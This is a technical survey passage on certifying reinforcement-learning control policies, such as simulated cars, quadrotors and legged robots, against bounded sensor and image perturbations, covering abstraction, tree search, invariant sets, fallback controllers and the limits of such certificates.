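Reinforcement learning is often used where nobody has written down the equations of motion. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents CAROL, which learns a model of the environment while it trains the policy and then passes boxes of values through both. This is a form of abstract interpretation, which runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. CAROL certifies expected reward, not safety.

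CAROL handles randomness by drawing many sequences of random events, computing a lower bound on the reward under any attack for each sequence, and averaging the bounds. This resembles certifying many random seeds. The method requires the random part of each outcome to be independent of the state and the action, which would exclude a road where hard braking makes the outcome less predictable.

In Yang and colleagues' own example, the state is a number that starts at 1, and the policy's action equals the number it observes. The next state is the sum of the state, the action and a random term that averages zero. The reward at each step is the state plus the action, so the expected total over two steps is 6 without an attack. If an attacker may change each observation by up to 0.5, the calculation runs as follows, leaving out the random term:

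- the first action lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the first reward between 1.5 and 2.5;
- the next state lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and the second action between 1 and 3;
- the second reward lies between 2.5 and 5.5, so the total lies between 4 and 8.

The certified expected reward is therefore 4.

Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four simulated robots with continuous controls. Its policies had higher certified rewards than those from other robust training methods. But the certificates covered perturbations of only 1/255, about 13 to 19 times smaller than those used in training, because the boxes grow too fast under larger ones. Even at 1/255, CAROL could no longer certify good performance on the robot Ant at 10 steps or on HalfCheetah at 20. Its guarantee is also only probabilistic, because the learned model may be wrong, and the allowance for this error grows with the horizon.

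### Grouping states by yes-or-no questions

Predicate abstraction groups states into one abstract state if they have the same answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the gap below 35 metres?" Even an infinite set of true states then becomes a finite graph. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues use it in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* to verify policies with discrete actions from every state that meets a starting condition.

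For each pair of abstract states and each action, a solver checks whether the policy takes that action in at least one state belonging to the first and can thereby reach the second. If so, the graph gets an arrow from the first to the second. If no path of arrows leads from a starting state to an unsafe one, the policy is safe for any number of steps. An action may have a range of outcomes, but the method records only which outcomes are possible, not their probabilities.

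A path to an unsafe state may be a false alarm. Suppose one abstract state contains every gap below 35 metres. A car can enter it with a gap of 34 metres, and a car with a gap of 2 metres can crash at the next step. The graph then contains a path to a crash even if every car that enters at 34 metres stops in time. The program removes such paths by adding questions, such as "is the gap below 10 metres?", and rebuilding the graph.

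Jain and colleagues replaced neural networks with policies made of many small decision trees, which they trained to imitate the networks. These policies performed about as well, and verifying them was typically orders of magnitude faster. The method does not include an attacker, but it could be extended to include one by adding arrows for every action that a perturbation within ε could cause.

### When sets work better than a tree of exact states

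Set propagation has an advantage over tree search when an attacker can cause many slightly different futures. If two actions are possible at each of 15 steps, the full tree has 65,535 nodes, while set propagation may need only 15 boxes after the starting one. If the boxes stay clear of the unsafe set, the paths don't need to be checked separately. Sets can also cover the time between decisions. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, show how a quadrotor could leave its safe corridor and return between two decision times, which an analysis of only those times would miss.

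A search tree is better than a single box when actions have very different effects. Suppose an attacker can make a car pass an obstacle safely on either the left or the right. A single box around the two positions also contains the obstacle, so the analysis reports a possible collision. A tree follows the two positions separately and finds both safe. Schilling and colleagues point out that a neural network with continuous output usually takes similar actions in similar states, which keeps the sets compact, whereas a decision tree can take very different actions in two neighbouring states.

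Their algorithm therefore combines the two approaches. It splits a set wherever the policy changes its action and follows each piece separately, so each node of the search is a set of states instead of a single state. They designed it for settings with finitely many actions and no attacker. Under attack, states near a boundary between actions would have to go into several branches, because a false reading could cause any of the actions there. Such a search could certify a region of starting states, but both the tree and the boxes would grow.

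When a policy observes camera images, verification is easier if the search tracks exact states. At each node of a TASC search, the verifier only has to consider changes to one correct image. A set of true states corresponds to infinitely many correct images, and bounding them all requires a mathematical model of how the camera produces an image from a state. Everett and colleagues say their method needs realistic models of cameras and other complex sensors before it can be used on real safety-critical systems.

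Marzari and colleagues note that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, so it is hard to tell how often each approach succeeds where the other fails.

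## What the certificate does not cover in deployment

A certificate for 15 steps remains valid if the car crashes at step 16, even though the crash may have become unavoidable during the certified steps. The invented car from the first section can't reach the parked vehicle within three steps, so a three-step search certifies every perturbation bound. But an attacker who makes the car hold its speed for all three steps leaves it 8 metres from the vehicle, travelling at 15 metres per second. It then needs 15 metres to stop, because it covers 10 metres in the first second of braking, 5 in the next and none in the third.

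### Making the last state safe

A longer horizon reveals more of the states that look safe at first but lead to failure later, but the search tree grows with every step. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) proves that, for a fixed policy, the set of states that stay safe for k steps cannot grow as k increases. A state is permanently safe only if it is in the set for every k. For a car that brakes fully from 15 metres per second, one safe step requires a gap of more than 10 metres. Two safe steps require more than 15 metres, which is also enough for any number of further steps, so the set stops shrinking at k = 2. In a more complicated system, the set may keep shrinking far beyond any horizon a tree search can reach.

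A search can instead require every path to end in a control invariant set. Every state in such a set is safe and has some action that leads to another state in the set. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that safety then continues beyond the horizon. For the invented car, the set contains every state in which the gap is longer than the stopping distance. A three-step search with this condition rejects the path on which the car holds its speed three times, so it certifies only bounds below 12 metres. A plain search needs a fourth step to find that limit. If the set is the largest possible one, the condition rejects only states from which no policy can guarantee safety for all time, as *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves.

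This condition ensures that a safe action exists, but a policy misled by an attack may not take it. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore defines a separate set of states that stay safe under the policy in use. With an attacker, every action in the possible-action set would have to lead back into that set of states. The lane-keeping car in the previous section has such a set, because errors of up to 0.8 metres never push it more than 0.8 metres from the centre.

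Alternatively, the car can switch to a controller that the attacker can't mislead. Braking to a standstill in a straight line requires no observations. *Neural NMPC through Signed Distance Field Encoding for Collision Avoidance* (2025) ends every robot plan with this manoeuvre and requires the whole stopping path to be free of obstacles. However, stopping is not always safe, because a stationary car on a motorway may be hit from behind and an aeroplane can't stop in the air.

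### Fallback controllers

If the system cannot stop, a designer can train a fallback controller. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) certifies only a small set of states within which a simple controller can keep the system forever, and trains a second policy to bring the system there within a fixed number of steps. The second policy needs no general proof, because simulating it from the current state shows whether it arrives safely. This method avoids computing the largest invariant set, which is often infeasible for systems with many state variables.

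Training a neural network to recognise the safe final states is a weaker approach that does not guarantee safety, because the network may accept a state from which a collision is unavoidable. In the experiments in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), such networks helped a robot avoid collisions, especially when it planned only a few steps ahead.

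Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023), in *ISAACS*, train a fallback policy against an opponent that disturbs the car's motion as harmfully as it can. They do not rely on this training for safety. Before the ordinary driving policy takes an action, their program checks what would happen if the car took that action once and then followed the fallback:

1. It simulates the fallback's path after the action.
2. Around this path, it computes sets that contain every state the allowed disturbances could cause.
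3. It enlarges the sets by the size of the car and checks them for collisions.

If there are none, the car takes the action. Otherwise it follows the fallback that passed the check earlier. In tests on a simulated car with five state variables, Hsu and colleagues found no violations with this filter, while simpler filters occasionally failed. In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues apply a related method to four-legged robots with 36 state variables. They tested it on physical robots by tugging at them and having them walk on terrain the model did not include.

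A guarantee inherited from a fallback controller may not cover collisions. In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) switch between a trained policy and a fallback that provably reaches a goal and stays there. The combination keeps this property, but they note that it does not detect or prevent safety constraint violations. For example, a car could scrape a wall on the way to its parking space and still satisfy the guarantee.

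### Repeating the search while the car drives

A car could also recompute its certificate at every step, so that it always covers the next 15 steps. Wu and colleagues intended TASC, which can stop at any time limit, for this kind of use. They also suggest that a trained network could classify simulated states as safe or unsafe, although the proof would then depend on that network's accuracy.

The main difficulty is knowing where to start the tree. TASC needs the true state, but a moving car has only an observation that the attacker may already have changed. In practice, the search has to start from every state consistent with what the car knows. A single starting state would be enough if the car had started from a known state and the simulator were perfect, because the car could then work out its present state from its past actions, without sensors.

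Suppose the invented car is travelling at 15 metres per second, knows its speed and reads a gap of 38 metres:

| What the car knows about the gap | Possible gaps | Safe for ε below |
|---|---|---|
| the exact value | 38 m | 12 m |
| the value to within 2 m | 36 to 40 m | 10 m |
| only the reading | 38 − ε to 38 + ε | 6 m |

In the last case, with ε = 6 metres, the true gap could be 44 metres. The car holds its speed and the gap shrinks to 29. A false reading of 35 then makes it hold its speed again, which leaves 14 metres, too little to stop in. The attacker uses the same error limit twice, first to hide where the car is and then to mislead the policy.

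Earlier readings can narrow the range of possible starting states. *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems* (Lan, 2023) uses an interval observer, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on the state despite disturbances and noisy measurements. The observer carries these limits forward from step to step, so it can exclude states that fit the latest reading but not the earlier ones. But a tree of exact states can't cover even a narrow range of starting states.

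*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) presents a method without tree search for protecting a system that estimates its state from images. At each step, the program allows for an attacker having changed every pixel by up to ε. It uses a verifier to bound the estimates for all possible original images, then widens the bounds by the estimator's largest error on undisturbed images. The resulting box contains the true state. The program accepts the controller's planned action only if it is safe from every state in the box. Otherwise it chooses the action whose worst outcome across those states is least bad.

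In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing along a runway 20 metres wide, an attack that changed pixels by up to 0.021 steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway, but the protected aircraft stayed on it. Each step took about 0.03 seconds, and the aircraft steers every 0.1 seconds. If verifying one node also took 0.03 seconds, a TASC search of 500 nodes would need 15 seconds.

GUARDIAN is fast partly because it computes in advance which states are still recoverable. The amount of computation this takes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the aircraft has only three. The safety proof also requires a single steering direction that helps in all the doubtful states, and the program has to check for this while it runs. If the aircraft might be close to either edge of the runway, no such direction exists.

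### When the simulator is wrong

The search proves that simulated states are safe when the policy receives simulated observations changed by at most ε. Real observations differ from simulated ones even without an attacker. If they differ by at most η in the same norm, the certificate still covers attacks of size up to ε − η, because the total change stays within ε. In the TASC experiments, the adversarial training used pixel changes of 1/255 to 3/255. A slightly different camera exposure could change pixels by that much before any attack begins.

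The simulated motion may also be wrong. If each simulated step of the invented car can add an error of up to half a metre to the gap, a simulated gap of 23 metres after two steps could really be 24. A reading 11 metres too high would then make the car hold its speed, so the limit on ε falls from 12 metres to 11.

Over longer horizons, the accumulated error depends on how the system responds to small differences. If each step adds an error of 0.2 metres and earlier errors neither grow nor shrink, the total after 15 steps is at most 3 metres. If earlier errors grow by 20% per step, it can reach 14 metres. A sound search has to treat each node as a region of that size, both when it checks for crashes and when it computes the possible actions. The TASC experiments counted any approach to within one unit of distance as unsafe, which allows for small position errors in the crash check but not in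 the sets of possible actions.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, include model error in a proof that covers unlimited time. A train at position x with speed v can stop before point e if

x + v² / (2B) ≤ e

where B is its braking rate. Suppose the real acceleration is the commanded one multiplied by an unknown factor θ, plus an unknown amount φ. The proof then replaces B with the lowest rate the brakes are certain to achieve, θ_min · B − φ_max. A train travelling at 20 metres per second with B = 5 needs 40 metres to stop. If θ could be as low as 0.8 and φ as high as 0.5, the guaranteed rate is only 3.5, and the train has to allow 57 metres.

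Under this guarantee, the train brakes 17 metres earlier than necessary when its brakes work perfectly. Feng and colleagues reduce this distance by measuring the actual acceleration during the journey and tightening the limits on θ and φ. Because the measurements are noisy, the resulting guarantee is probabilistic.

### From simulation to physical robots

When nobody can bound the simulator's error, engineers have to test how well a guarantee transfers. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, verify policies by simulating randomly drawn starting states and disturbances. They accept a policy only if every run satisfies the constraints and reaches the required performance. They can then be 99% confident that at most 1% of such cases would fail.

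The program alternates between training and verification while it enlarges the region of starting states. The final region was 6 times as large as one derived mathematically from a linear model for balancing a pole on a cart, and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. The final policies worked on a physical cart and a physical quadrotor, even in the wind from a large fan.

The controller with the mathematical proof failed on the real quadrotor when the fan was on. Its proof covered only the linear model. Passing the statistical test in one simulator also did not ensure safety in another. Quadrotor policies from the first training stage had passed it over a smaller region, but neither completed its course in a more detailed simulator, possibly because the course took them outside that region.

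This verification used random disturbances, so it provides no guarantee against an attacker. Curcio and colleagues leave a closer link between statistical verification and real-world guarantees to future work.

### What a bound on pixels means

A limit of 3/255 per pixel fits an attacker who wants to alter the digital image between the camera and the policy without being noticed. It does not cover a sticker on a road sign, glare or mud on the lens, because each of these changes some pixels by much more than the limit. Even a shadow that darkens the scene by 10% changes the brightest pixels by about 25/255. The certificate also covers many attacks that someone with a sticker could never carry out, because they require adjusting every pixel separately.

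The tree search would also work against stickers if a verifier could compute which actions they might cause. For a sticker covering a 10-by-10 square of an 84-by-84 image, the verifier could let those 100 pixels take any value. But it would have to repeat the computation for 5,625 positions at every node, and the bounds would probably be loose.

Certificates also depend on assumptions about the attacker's access. In the TASC experiments, the policy knew the car's own position and the attacker could not falsify it, so those certificates do not cover a false GPS signal. The usual attack model also assumes that the attacker knows the policy, which a real attacker may not. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built attacks within a norm bound without access to the policy, using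 recordings of safe behaviour and practice in a similar environment.

A narrow certificate can still be useful. When a policy reads a few sensors, the bound has a direct physical meaning. If a manufacturer guarantees that a distance sensor is accurate to within 5 metres, a certificate for 11 metres covers every error within the specification. Engineers can also test the assumptions separately, for example by measuring the sensor's errors and the car's braking distance. For images, the search may be most useful when it finds a real attack, because a policy that crashes after pixel changes of 1/255 has a serious defect whether or not it can cope with stickers.

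Someone writing a sales brochure could easily shorten "no change of up to 1/255 per pixel causes a collision within 15 steps from this starting state" to "certified safe", which is dangerous because it omits the limits on attack size, number of steps and starting state.

### Attacks on timing

A tree search assumes that the policy acts at fixed intervals. Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-One Attack*, point out that real-time systems usually run a controller once per period but not always at the same moment within it. They attacked a simulated running robot that used the strongest defence then available. Changing only the robot's observations degraded its performance 195% more than the best earlier attack did. When they also shifted the times at which the policy ran, the figure rose to 522%.

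These results concern reward, but delays can also cause crashes. At 15 metres per second, a car travels 1.5 metres further if it brakes a tenth of a second late. A search could include delays of limited length as model error, but this would make the regions at each node larger.

### Policies with memory

Some policies use several past observations, all of which the attacker may have changed. Wu and colleagues describe extending TASC to a finite number of past observations as straightforward. Keeping the search sound is straightforward, because the verifier can let every observation in the policy's memory vary by up to ε, including those from before the starting state, which may already have been false.

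The search becomes less precise when the policy uses earlier readings, because the attacker can't go back and change them. Suppose each reading can be wrong by at most ε = 4 metres and the policy uses its two latest readings. It brakes at step 1 only if the errors in readings 0 and 1 add up to −6 metres or less. It holds its speed at step 2 only if the errors in readings 1 and 2 add up to 6 metres or more. Each action is possible by itself, but the two can't happen together because the error in reading 1 would have to be both at most −2 metres and at least 2 metres.

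A search that examines each step separately would still follow this path. TASC could therefore miss the true limit by more than one step of its schedule, even with a verifier that is complete at each step. To exclude such paths, the verifier would have to analyse all the decisions on a path together.

Short memories are manageable for small networks. Rober and colleagues tested an estimator that receives the last three sets of distance measurements, and their filter took about 0.004 seconds per step. A recurrent network is harder to handle because its memory can preserve the effect of every false reading since the start. Each branch of the tree would need a set of possible memory contents alongside the exact true state, and that set could grow at every step.

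### Rounding errors

The mathematics behind a verifier usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. A single-precision number holds about seven significant digits, and a neural network may add thousands of rounded products. Suppose the exact upper bound for accelerating is 0.6200001 and the exact lower bound for braking is 0.6200000, so accelerating belongs in the possible-action set. If rounding lowers the upper bound to 0.6199999, the verifier wrongly excludes accelerating and is no longer sound.

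A careful verifier keeps rounding errors from invalidating its bounds by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. It can also require the bounds to differ by more than the largest possible rounding error before it excludes an action. This adds branches only where two scores are almost equal.

The computer in the car may round numbers differently from the one that ran the verifier. The difference can be large if engineers compress the network to 8-bit numbers to run it on a cheaper chip. They then have to verify the compressed network, because its actions may differ from those of the original even without an attack.
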